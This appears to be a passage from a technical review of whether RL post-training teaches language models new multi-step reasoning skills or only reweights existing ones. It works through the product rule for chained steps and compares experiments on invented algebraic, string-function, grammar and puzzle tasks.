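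Researchers can tell which of these happened by saving checkpoints during training and identifying the one that produced the first rewarded answer to the problem. If that checkpoint already succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, the probability rose from 10^-30 to 0.001, a factor of 10^27, before any reward on that problem. Rewarding sampled successes on the problem itself accounts only for the remaining factor of 900. Retraining without the easier prompts, step rewards or hints would show which of them the earlier rise depended on.

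## How better single steps make long chains likely

Training can make a correct answer far more likely before ever rewarding it, for example by improving steps that the answer shares with easier problems. When a solution has many steps, a small improvement in each makes it much more likely that all of them are right.

### The product rule

Suppose a solution takes M steps, the model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. The solution then succeeds with probability p^M.

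If each step has a probability p = 0.3 of being right, a five-step solution succeeds with probability 0.3^5, or 0.0024. If training raises p to 0.7, this becomes 0.7^5, or 0.17. The probability of getting each step right slightly more than doubles, but the probability of completing the whole solution rises 69-fold. In longer chains, much smaller improvements per step can produce a large gain. A model that gets 90% of steps right completes a 100-step solution with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.99^100, or 0.37.

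Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a given probability s:

H = ln s / ln p

For s = 50%, H is about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes H about ten times larger, although a rise from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps.

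The product rule also explains why outcome-reward RL learns more easily from short problems. If p is 0.3, a group of eight answers includes a correct one 94% of the time for a one-step problem, but 2% of the time for a five-step problem. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), a reward for the final answer strengthens a step only as much as that step raises the chance of final success. Under the product rule, getting one of the five steps right raises that chance from zero to 0.3^4, or 0.008. In real problems, a faulty step sometimes leads to the right answer too, and if it does so as often as the correct step, training may converge on the faulty one.

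### Training on single operations

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model only on single steps can make it succeed at chains of steps. They generated problems in four algebraic systems with unusual notation, so models could not rely on memorised answers. Each system has a rule for combining two elements into a third.

| System | Element | How two elements combine |
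|---|---|---|
| Encrypted History | A move forwards or backwards, with its distance in base 7 and letters as digits | Add the signed distances |
| Enigma | Three letters | Add the letters in each position, modulo 26 |
| Knitting | A string of stitches and reversed stitches | Join the strings and cancel neighbouring opposites |
| Rubik's Cube | A sequence of face turns | Join the sequences and reduce the result to a standard form |

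In the first system, for example, FWD(ad) is a move of 3 forward and BACK(ef) is a move of 33 backward. Together they make a move of 30 backward, which the model has to write as BACK(ec).

Wang and colleagues ran 100 steps of GRPO on six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, most of them already instruction-tuned. The training set contained 3,200 problems per system, or 12,800 in all, each with a single operation, so no model received a reward for a chain. The 800 test problems had two to five operations.

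Before training, the models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was 0.60. Accuracy fell roughly as p^M, where M is the number of operations and p is the chance of getting a single operation right.

To test the product rule more directly, the researchers gave the models each operation of a chain separately, with the correct intermediate result supplied. They multiplied the success rates and compared the product with the success rate on the whole problem. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.96 for the trained models and the original Qwen models. The original Llama and Gemma models mostly scored near zero on both measures. A high correlation means that the product predicts well which problems are easier, but it doesn't show that the predicted rates are accurate.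 The correlation would be perfect even if the true rate were always half the product.

Part of the gain may also have come from learning the notation. The checker required the final answer to match exactly, and the average reward on single-operation training problems started near zero and rose sharply. A model that had only learned how to write its answers would improve on both single operations and chains.

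Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously done well, while the Qwen models mostly kept their skills. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to the training objective. Because it maximises average reward, training can make a model worse at one skill if gains in others outweigh the loss. These losses compound in chains because of the product rule. If success on one operation falls from 95% to 60%, a chain that uses it three times succeeds only a quarter as often as before.

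### Twenty successes in 8,192 samples

Wang and colleagues conclude that RLVR gives models new capabilities. By their definition, a model lacks a capability if it produces no solution "despite exhaustive sampling". In practice, they drew 128 samples and used the rule of three to set the threshold for success probability at about 0.023. The model in their five-step example has a success probability of 0.0024, so they count it as incapable.

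But if that model solves the problem with probability 0.0024, 8,192 samples, as many as Wu and colleagues drew on some benchmarks, would contain about 20 correct solutions. A set of 128 samples would contain at least one 27% of the time, so whether the model counts as capable depends partly on luck. A gain from that starting probability is compatible with an account in which fine-tuning selects among whole answers the model could already produce.

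The gain in the experiment can't have come from selecting and reinforcing the models' rare successes on chains, because training never used any chains. The improvement must have transferred from single operations.

In principle, the same kind of transfer could make a model produce answers that nobody could find by sampling. If training raises success on each step from 50% to 97%, success on a 30-step chain rises from about one in a billion to 40%. A chain of five operations is too short to show a change of that size.

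### Rare worked examples in the training data

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the training data already contain complete step-by-step solutions, but only rarely. The task, parity, is to find the product of a row of numbers that are each 1 or −1. Short examples contain only the row and the answer, while long examples also include every running product as the numbers are multiplied one at a time.

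For a row of 50 numbers, the short examples are practically impossible to learn from, because even knowing 49 of the numbers doesn't help predict the answer. The long examples are easy to learn from, because each step multiplies only two numbers. After pretraining on a mixture of both, the models wrote a long, correct solution about as often as long examples occurred in the data. Otherwise they guessed, and were right half the time.

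Under greedy decoding, however, models did no better than chance if long examples made up less than about a third of the data, even after millions of examples. The threshold follows from the first two tokens. Let a be the share of long examples. Every long solution begins by repeating the first number in the row. A short guess stops after one number, which matches the first number in the row half the time. Once the model has written that first number, the odds that it is writing a long solution are therefore a to (1 − a)/2. Greedy decoding picks the more probable option, so the model continues only if a is above 1/3.

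RL can move a model past this threshold. In the simplest version, the model writes many solutions, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those. All the long solutions pass the check but only half of the short ones do, so each round doubles the odds of a long solution. A share that starts at 1% passes one third after six rounds. A share that starts at one in a million takes 19 rounds, and the first round needs about a million samples to include even one long solution. The number of samples needed roughly halves with each later round.

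Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this procedure works for a simplified model built from linear predictors, provided the share of long examples does not shrink exponentially with the length of the row. In their transformer experiments, a quarter of the examples were long. RL raised greedy accuracy from chance to 100% with a tiny fraction of the number of pretraining examples, and the answers grew from one token to 50.

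This is a clear case of selection among modes. The model has a careful mode and a guessing mode, and RL shifts probability toward the careful one. Pretraining had already taught the model to compute parity, though someone who saw only the greedy outputs might think RL did.

The same pattern appeared when small models multiplied two five-digit numbers. Their greedy accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. With seven-digit numbers and only 10% long examples, the models had not learned the step-by-step method during pretraining, and RL failed. On parity, starting RL too early sometimes produced longer answers that were still wrong. RL could make the step-by-step method more common only after the model had learned to carry out its steps.

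Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K problems, with written reasoning in only 5% of the examples. RL quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned only on examples with reasoning, and then higher. By the end, its answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that RL first drew on the rare examples with reasoning and later on what the model had learned in pretraining. Selection from the fine-tuning data can't explain the later gains, though selection from the pretraining data might.

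### Small changes to steps, huge changes to answers

The product rule leads to a dispute about what counts as selection. Suppose again that training raises the success rate on each step from 90% to 99%.

| Steps in the solution | Success before training | Success after training | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 117 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 14,000 |
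| 200 | 0.00000007% | 13% | 190 million |

Training reweighted each step only modestly. The base model already made the right choice nine times in ten, and training multiplied that probability by 1.1. The factor in the last column grows with the length of the problem, although the two models are the same in every row. Since training made the same change to every step, it would be strange to say that it selected existing abilities for short problems and created new ones for long problems.

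Studies of individual tokens support this reading. *Sparse but Critical* found that RL leaves most next-token predictions nearly unchanged and, where it does change them, usually promotes tokens that the base model already ranked among its top three. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed predictions at far more positions. When the researchers replaced tokens in the base model's answers with the RL model's choices, accuracy rose gradually with the number of replacements, as we would expect if the gain came from many small decisions. On AIME 2025, replacing about 13 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 5% to over 14%.

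The same training made the model much more likely to get a whole proof right, which requires all 200 steps to be correct. The base model would need about 1.4 billion attempts to solve the 200-step problem once, while the trained model needs seven or eight. If selection means choosing among finished answers that the base model produces, it could not close that gap in practice, because there would be no correct answer to choose.

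People who count by whole answers can also object that counting by steps makes almost any change look small if the steps are small enough. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 65,536 is equivalent to making 16 yes/no choices. Turning a network that picks tokens uniformly at random into one that always writes a particular correct proof only doubles the probability of each correct choice, from 1/2 to 1, even though the first network has no mathematical ability.

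Training can also change single-token probabilities more drastically, as *Rebellious Student* (2026) shows with its method. Where the trained model's predictions differed substantially from the base model's, its top choice was a token with a base probability below 0.001 more than ten times as often as with the comparison methods.

### A selection account must name its unit

Both readings describe the same probabilities, so measuring them cannot show which is right. The readings make different predictions only if a defender of the selection account says what training selects.

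If the selection account applies to whole answers, it can be tested by setting a sampling budget in advance. The 30-step chain whose probability rises from one in a billion to 40% would then refute it.

If selection acts on single steps, the selection account is consistent with a trained model producing a long chain that the base model almost never completes. To test this version of the account, a researcher first measures how often the base model gets each kind of step right when given correct intermediate results. If the account is right, the base model's success rate on every step in the trained model's solutions should be above a stated minimum, such as 5%. Multiplying the step success rates should also give the success rate of the whole chain, both before and after training.

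If training also multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at every step, the tester can predict the trained model's performance on chains without running it on any. Suppose a chain has three steps, which the base model gets right 90%, 90% and 50% of the time, so it should complete the whole chain 41% of the time. If training raises the first kind of step to 99%, it has multiplied the odds by 11. The same factor would raise the third step to 92%, so the trained model should complete the whole chain 90% of the time. A much lower success rate would count against this version of the account.

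The step version fits Wang and colleagues' correlations but fails badly in Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026). Three small models each performed two simple operations on five-digit strings with nearly perfect accuracy when asked for one at a time. The product rule predicts nearly perfect accuracy on chains of two to four operations too, but each model failed all 9,600 of its attempts, 64 on each of 150 problems. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), training on single operations also helped much less than training on chains, reaching 14.8% on longer, unseen chains compared with 42.6%.

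A defender could reply that choosing the next operation and carrying the result forward are also steps, and that Qu's models had not mastered them. This reply is reasonable if someone can measure those steps separately. Qu proposes giving the model the first part of a correct solution and recording how often it completes the rest. If the model succeeds much more often with that start, the difficulty lies in putting operations together. Without such a measurement, a defender could explain any failed chain by claiming that the model lacked some further step.

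He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason why single-step accuracy may not carry over. They prove that

chance of failure on a chain ≤ C × error rate on single steps

where C compares how often each situation arises over a whole chain with how often it arises in the single-step problems. The bound doesn't require errors to be independent. If a 100-step chain presents the same mixture of situations as the single-step problems, C is 100, and an error rate of 0.1% guarantees at least 90% success. But if some situation is 20 times as common in chains, C is at least 2,000, and the bound guarantees nothing. A situation that never arises in single-step problems, such as having to choose between two operations that are both ready, makes the bound useless even if the model never fails a single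 step.

### When errors are not independent

The product rule assumes errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Real errors often cluster because some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on half of its ten-step problems and 50% on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 74.5%, and 0.745^10 is about 5%. But it solves about 90% of the easier problems and almost none of the harder ones, which is about 45% overall. Multiplying average rates can therefore make a base model look far less capable than it is. Testers can avoid this error by multiplying the step rates for each problem before averaging, as Wang and colleagues' comparison does.

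Clustering may also explain why a well-known model of AI agents needed correcting. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing per unit of task length, so its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. Ord, who originally proposed this hypothesis, withdraws it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The chance of failure falls as a task continues, so agents succeed on long tasks more often than the constant-rate model predicts. One possible reason is that agents fail early on the tasks that are hard for them, so the attempts still going are mostly on easier ones.

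Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its 15-turn sequences without a mistake. The researchers then edited the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but also got worse as the share of errors rose.

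When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, which they had learned to do through RL, their accuracy stayed steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. RL can therefore improve performance on chains by stopping one error from leading to another. Tests of single steps with correct inputs would not show this benefit.

The number of steps is also hard to define. A popular argument holds that if a model makes an error on 1% of tokens, an answer of 100 tokens is correct only 37% of the time. By the same reasoning, a 5,000-token answer would be correct about once in 10^22 attempts, yet models often write correct answers of that length. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) responds by separating k key tokens from the other n − k:

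P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two groups, and e_non is much lower. If an answer becomes twice as long but still depends on 20 key decisions, its chance of success hardly changes. The M in the product rule should therefore count the decisions that can ruin an answer, not all of its tokens.

### Checking and correcting

The product rule also assumes that any mistake makes the final answer wrong. In the parity task, a second mistake cancels the first. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time, the product rule gives a success rate of 0.5%, but the final answer is right about half the time. The extra correct answers are luck, so a test of the step version has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

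A model can also complete long chains more often by noticing mistakes and redoing those steps. Suppose it gets 90% of steps right, notices 90% of its mistakes and retries each of those steps once. Its effective accuracy per step is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 98.1%. Over 100 steps, its success rate rises from 0.003% to 15%, even though its first-try accuracy on each step is still 90%.

Some models seem able to check their work but rarely do so unprompted. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably correct an error when it appears in someone else's text but leave the same error in their own. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. If RL makes a model write "Wait" more often at the right moments, a defender of selection can fairly say that RL promoted an ability the model already had.

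If a step-level account includes checking, researchers must also measure checking in the base model by recording how often the model detects its own mistakes and how often it then fixes them. If a trained model solves chains more often than the product of its first-try step success rates allows, better first-try steps can't be the whole explanation. The detection and correction rates would show whether checking explains the rest.

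## Experiments on tasks the base model never solves

When fine-tuning teaches a model to solve a new kind of mathematics problem, a defender of the selection account can always suggest that the pretraining data contained similar solutions. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by inventing a task, because they then know which examples of it the model has seen. They teach the model made-up operations one at a time, withhold the combinations, and test whether reinforcement learning produces them. A program can check the model's answers and often every step.

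In most of these experiments, the base model is an existing chat model after supervised fine-tuning on the invented operations. "Never solves" means that it failed every one of a fixed number of attempts. By the rule of three, a model that fails a problem 1,024 times out of 1,024 could still have a success probability of up to about 0.3% per attempt.

### From pairs of functions to longer chains

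Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent duplicate letters. The model first worked through examples with each function's definition in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these edited examples, so it had to remember what each name meant.

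They then ran RL with a pass/fail reward for the final string, 16 attempts per problem and no KL penalty. Level 1 problems apply one function, Level 2 problems nest two, as in func_2(func_16(x)), and so on. RL trained the model on one set of functions, and the tests used the others, which the model had seen only one at a time.

After RL on Level 1 alone, accuracy was about 90% on Level 1, below 25% on Level 2, and near zero from Level 3 up. If composing were automatic, the product rule would predict about 81% on Level 2. RL on Level 2 raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on Level 3 and from 1% to about 15% on Level 4, though training included no problems at those levels.

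Yuan and colleagues also ran a version of the test that Li and Liu's work suggests, comparing RL with training on the model's own correct answers. After several rounds of this training on the same Level 2 problems, the model reached only 15% on Level 2 and never more than 2.6% on Level 3, while the RL model reached 64% and 27%. Imitating selected correct answers was therefore not enough to match RL, though RL also learns from failures.

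A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the mistakes on Level 3. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the responses ignored the composition, for example by analysing only one function. Most of the others misread the nesting. After RL on pairs, no response ignored the composition, and the most common mistake was applying a single function wrongly.

The improvement also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles, and 35% after RL on string functions alone. A model without those basics failed completely.

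These results do not refute a selection account of whole answers. The base model already solved Level 3 problems about one time in 20, so that gain is compatible with selection. On Level 5, the RL model's lead grew from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, which Yuan and colleagues call clear evidence of a new skill. But the lead would also grow with more attempts if training multiplied the odds of rare successes by a constant. For example, if training raised the success probability on every problem from 10^-5 to 10^-3, the lead would be 0.1 points with one attempt and 63 with 1,024.

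The choice of training problems is better evidence. RL never rewarded a Level 5 answer, or any answer that combined two of the test functions, so something other than reinforcing lucky examples of those answers made them more likely.

The mode form of the account explains this more easily. Llama had presumably seen many nested function calls in ordinary code, so it may already have had a mode that works through them from the inside out. RL on pairs could have given that mode more weight, which would also explain the transfer to Countdown. Researchers could test this by telling the base model to evaluate the innermost function first. If its accuracy on Level 3 jumped to 30%, that would mean the base model already had the mode.

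### Two strategies and a missing skill

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a case where RL did not teach composition. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and a made-up number system where the numbers 0 to 10 have scrambled names and all arithmetic is modulo 11. In evaluation problems, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and has to find the result. In inversion problems, it gets the result and has to find the starting number.

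Either kind of problem can be solved forwards, by following the operations in order, or backwards, by undoing them from the end. Forward reasoning suits evaluation, and backward reasoning suits inversion. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the model on 2,048 worked examples with two to five steps, then ran RL with a pass/fail reward and eight attempts per problem. The RL and test problems had six to nine steps.

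| Strategies in the worked examples | Evaluation, before RL | Evaluation, after RL | Inversion, before RL | Inversion, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Either, at random | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

Within about 40 training steps, the model that started with both strategies learned to use each where it works. This is selection among modes, with weights that depend on the prompt. The models that started with one strategy never learned the other.

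The table also tests the claim that fine-tuning changes only the weights of modes, not the modes themselves. Under that claim, no model can beat its best mode. If the backward-only model is a fair guide, the best mode for inversion succeeded 38.9% of the time before RL, yet the mixed model reached 94.1% after RL on harder problems, so RL must also have improved the model's backward reasoning. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead used easy problems with two to five steps for RL, the mixed model reached only 32.2% on inversion and 91.5% on evaluation, which is within the limit, so the same algorithm only reweighted modes on easy problems.

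They then tested composition, using problems with three to five parts in which the answer to each part feeds into the next. RL improved performance substantially when the worked examples had included two-part problems, but not at all when they had included only single problems, even though the model had the separate skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

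The KL penalty can't explain the failure. At the coefficient of 0.05 used in the experiments, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by about 490 million. A complete lack of reward is also unlikely to explain it. There are only 11 possible answers, so a blind guess is right 9% of the time, and with eight guesses per problem, more than half the groups would contain a success. But rewarding lucky guesses can't teach a method that none of the sampled answers uses. The models that used the wrong strategy scored 11% to 12%, close to the rate for guessing, and hundreds of RL steps did not help them.

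### Skills trained separately

Similar failures occur in more ordinary mathematics. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate 40 kinds of problems with answers correct by construction. They trained Qwen models with RL on separate skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial. They then tested the models on problems that combined these skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The models improved on harder versions of familiar problems, but their gains on combinations were limited. They improved little or not at all on problems that required an unfamiliar strategy.

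Yuan and colleagues think the reason is that OMEGA's training never rewarded combining skills. An experiment by He and colleagues, who also proved the bound on failures in chains, supports this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to update data structures such as arrays and search trees, with a pass/fail reward for the final state. They trained one version on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of steps.

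Training on single operations helped only slightly with long runs of insertions. It helped little or not at all when insertions and deletions alternated, and accuracy stayed close to the base model's as the number of switches grew. On a task that splits into branches and later merges the results, the version trained on single operations and the version trained on sequences both did single operations almost perfectly. As problems got longer, the accuracy of the version trained on single operations soon fell to near zero, while the version trained on sequences did much better.

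Training on single operations may have worked better in the Sharper Primitives study partly because its chains repeat one kind of operation instead of switching between kinds. Each algebraic system in the study has only one rule for combining two elements.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* separates skills from routing, the choice of which earlier results go into the next step. Its experiments use 24 of Yuan and colleagues' functions and ten routing patterns. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on three-step solutions, then removed eight functions from the RL problems. Performance on deeper chains that used those functions recovered when the researchers added back chains containing them, but not when they added the functions back one at a time. Removing a routing pattern had a similar effect. RL also improved performance on new combinations most when its problems did not overlap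 with the supervised examples.

*RL Grokking Recipe*, from a group that shares several members with OMEGA's, reports an exception. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on problems with one complication each, such as gravity or a moving container, it solved 60–70% of problems with two complications, compared with almost none before RL. The paper's explanation is that pieces of code can be merged, while combining mathematical skills requires a new line of reasoning. Pretraining may also have helped, because a model trained on a lot of code has seen many programs made of separate modules.

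### A long plateau and a sudden rise

*RL Grokking Recipe* also reports a model learning a task it had never solved before. The task comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in that form. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains a given pattern of colours and reject the rest.

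Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so its average success probability was probably below about 0.02%, although it could have been higher on a few puzzles. RL with a pass/fail reward made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program handled correctly. This reward soon stopped rising, and fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct. One likely reason is that poor programs can also earn credit. For example, a program that rejects every input passes every test in which rejection is correct.

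When the researchers switched back to the pass/fail reward, the share of correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Each step used 768 programs, so at a success rate of one in 10,000, a correct one would appear about every 13 steps, which may be often enough for learning to start. At a rate of 10^-12, a run of this length would almost certainly produce none.

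Without partial credit, the model could still master the target family if it first trained on puzzles about matching repeated colour patterns. Training on puzzles that treat colours as binary digits did not help, although they were about as difficult. So the practice puzzles had to require a similar method, not just be similarly difficult. On a harder family of puzzles, even partial credit never led to a correct program.

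A selection account can describe the successful run as a series of selections, first of programs that pass a few more tests and later of programs that pass all of them. The programs favoured at each stage may have been reasonably common at the time. But the original model might never have written the final programs in practice, so an account that compares only the original and final models has to allow the original model far more than 128 attempts.

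### Shortcuts that no training example contained

The researchers in these studies controlled the invented task but not what the model had learned in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that RL might have amplified ways of composing that the model already had in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. They avoid this problem by training a 12-layer Transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar.

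The grammar has 20 symbols, each of which can expand into one or more longer strings. If b can become dff, then dff can also contract to b. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions. In RL, the model had at most 256 tokens to contract a long word to a target symbol, writing out each move. It earned a reward if its output had the right format and ended in the target symbol, even if some moves broke the rules.

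At difficulty 1, the shortest solution made of single contractions fits within 256 tokens. Each further level adds one contraction, so from difficulty 2 on, a model can succeed only by taking shortcuts. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of problems at difficulty 1, 18.8% at difficulty 2, 6.3% at difficulty 3, and none at difficulties 4 and 5.

RL used only problems of difficulty 1 to 3, with 60% at difficulty 1. The trained model still solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. It had developed new, valid shortcuts, such as turning bae directly into a when ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, or making two independent contractions in one move. These shortcuts became common only after thousands of training steps, and the model increasingly reused ones it had found before.

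As in Yuan and colleagues' study, training on the model's own accepted answers worked less well. It was faster at first but then levelled off, with many moves that broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by how GRPO uses failures. Suppose a group of G answers contains n successes, and a certain kind of move appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Up to a positive factor, GRPO changes the probability of that move in proportion to

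k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If an invalid move appears in 2 of 4 successes and 9 of 12 failures, GRPO discourages it because its rate is lower in successes (0.5) than in failures (0.75). Training on accepted answers ignores the failures and teaches the model to copy the move from the two successes that contain it.

Pretraining still mattered. During RL, the model found shortcuts earlier and used them more if the pretraining data contained long runs of contractions. In a control experiment, the data contained as many contractions overall but fewer in a row, and RL did much worse. The base model needed experience of carrying out reductions over several steps, even though its pretraining data contained no shortcuts.

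The zeros at difficulties 4 and 5 partly reflect the token limit. The pretrained model might solve some of these problems with single contractions if it could write 400 tokens. A defender of selection could then argue that RL only taught the model to write more briefly, but would have to concede that the short solutions were new in practice. Sampling the pretrained model with a higher limit would show how much of the gain this objection explains.

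Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits with unfamiliar names for the gates. Supervised examples showed it how to remove one gate at a time. On four sets of 40 circuits that were too long for this method, the model rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that neither the examples nor the RL problems had required. But Qwen's pretraining data surely included Boolean algebra, so this experiment is weaker evidence of a new method than the one with the artificial grammar.

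### A map instead of a yes or no

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu argues that the question of whether RL creates new abilities has no general answer, because the result depends on the base model's starting point. Qu proposes measuring two things before RL. Full-solution support is how often the model solves whole problems within the largest feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model performs each required operation in isolation, scored by the least reliable operation.

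| | Primitive coverage high | Primitive coverage low |
|---|---|---|
| **Full-solution support high** | RL amplifies existing solutions | The measurements are suspect |
| **Full-solution support low** | The model has to learn to combine operations | The model has to learn missing operations |

Qu tested the map with two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the string to the left and adding 3 to its first digit. Three small models received different amounts of supervised training, then 150 steps of RL in which only a fully correct solution earned a reward. The next table shows single-attempt success before and after RL on chains that mix the two operations.

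| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, then 300 mixed chains | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, then 100 mixed chains | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, then 300 mixed chains | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

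Both Qwen models could perform each operation almost perfectly, but RL did not improve them until they had seen some mixed chains. Gemma improved without seeing any, although it had failed all 9,600 attempts on the test problems before RL. Qu then found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each.

Six successes in 128,000 attempts is a rate of about 5 × 10^-5. At that rate, 9,600 attempts would produce 0.45 successes on average, with a 64% chance of none. A model with a small but usable success rate would therefore often have no successes in 9,600 attempts, as Gemma did. The Qwen models also had none, but their success rates may have been far lower.

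The second row of results is a problem for the map. After training on rotation and 300 mixed chains, the models scored 1% or less on the addition by itself, yet they sometimes performed it correctly within a chain, and RL built on those successes. Researchers testing an account of selection among steps should therefore measure steps in the middle of a correct solution, because the account would fail here if they measured steps in isolation. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts.

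### Why the experiments disagree

Most of the conflicts make sense once we account for what each model had seen before RL and how often it could earn a useful reward.

| Study | Combinations in the examples before RL | Problems used in RL | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Pairs of functions | Gains on longer chains |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Three to five parts | No gain |
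| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two-part problems | Three to five parts | Large gain |
| Qu | None | Two to four operations | Gain for one model of three |
| *RL Grokking Recipe* | None in the new language | Colour-pattern puzzles, pass/fail reward | No gain |
| *RL Grokking Recipe* | None in the new language | The same puzzles, partial credit first | Nearly 100% |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Random chains of single moves | Difficulties 1 to 3 | Gains on difficulties 4 and 5 |

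Yuan and colleagues trained on the shortest combinations, which their model could sometimes get right. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RL with three-part problems. They also used a model less than a fifth the size and eight attempts per problem instead of 16. Their model might have learned to compose if RL had started with two-part problems. Nobody has run that experiment, which would show whether the supervised examples were essential or only supplied the first successes.

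Training on short combinations isn't always enough for RL to teach a model longer ones. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Yuan and colleagues' string task with a small Transformer that had already trained on one and two operations. When RL used only chains of five operations, the model never produced a correct answer, so it earned no reward, even with twice the computing budget of the successful method.

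That method first had the model predict the result of each operation in turn, with each prediction becoming the next input. A program joined the predictions into full solutions, and the model briefly trained on them. Only 77% of these solutions were correct, but RL then made steady progress. Apart from the rule for joining steps, all the information came from the model. The model could do each step when asked for it separately, but it was too unlikely to write all five correctly in one answer for RL alone to work.

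Mixing easy and hard problems is another way to solve the same problem. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar, most RL problems were at difficulty 1, where the pretrained model sometimes succeeded. Rewards for those successes improved the basic moves and later led to shortcuts that also worked on harder problems. Partial credit did something similar for the Manufactoria puzzles. In both cases, the learner avoided the theoretical barrier to finding rare answers because it was rewarded for something more common than the final answer.

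*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* gives a formula for how much a useful move gains. Suppose a model makes the move in a fraction q of its answers, and answers with the move succeed more often by Δ than answers without it. If s is the overall success rate, the move's share among correct answers exceeds its share among all answers by

q(1 − q)Δ / s

If a move appears in 1% of answers and raises the chance of success from 10% to 60%, it appears in 5.7% of the correct answers, so training on those answers makes it more common. If the same move appears in only one answer in 10^12, its share of the correct answers is about 6 in 10^12. The paper's condition for RL to help is that q, the fraction of the base model's answers that contain the move, lies strictly between 0 and 1. A softmax model meets that condition for every move it can write, so in practice whether RL helps depends on how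 large q is.

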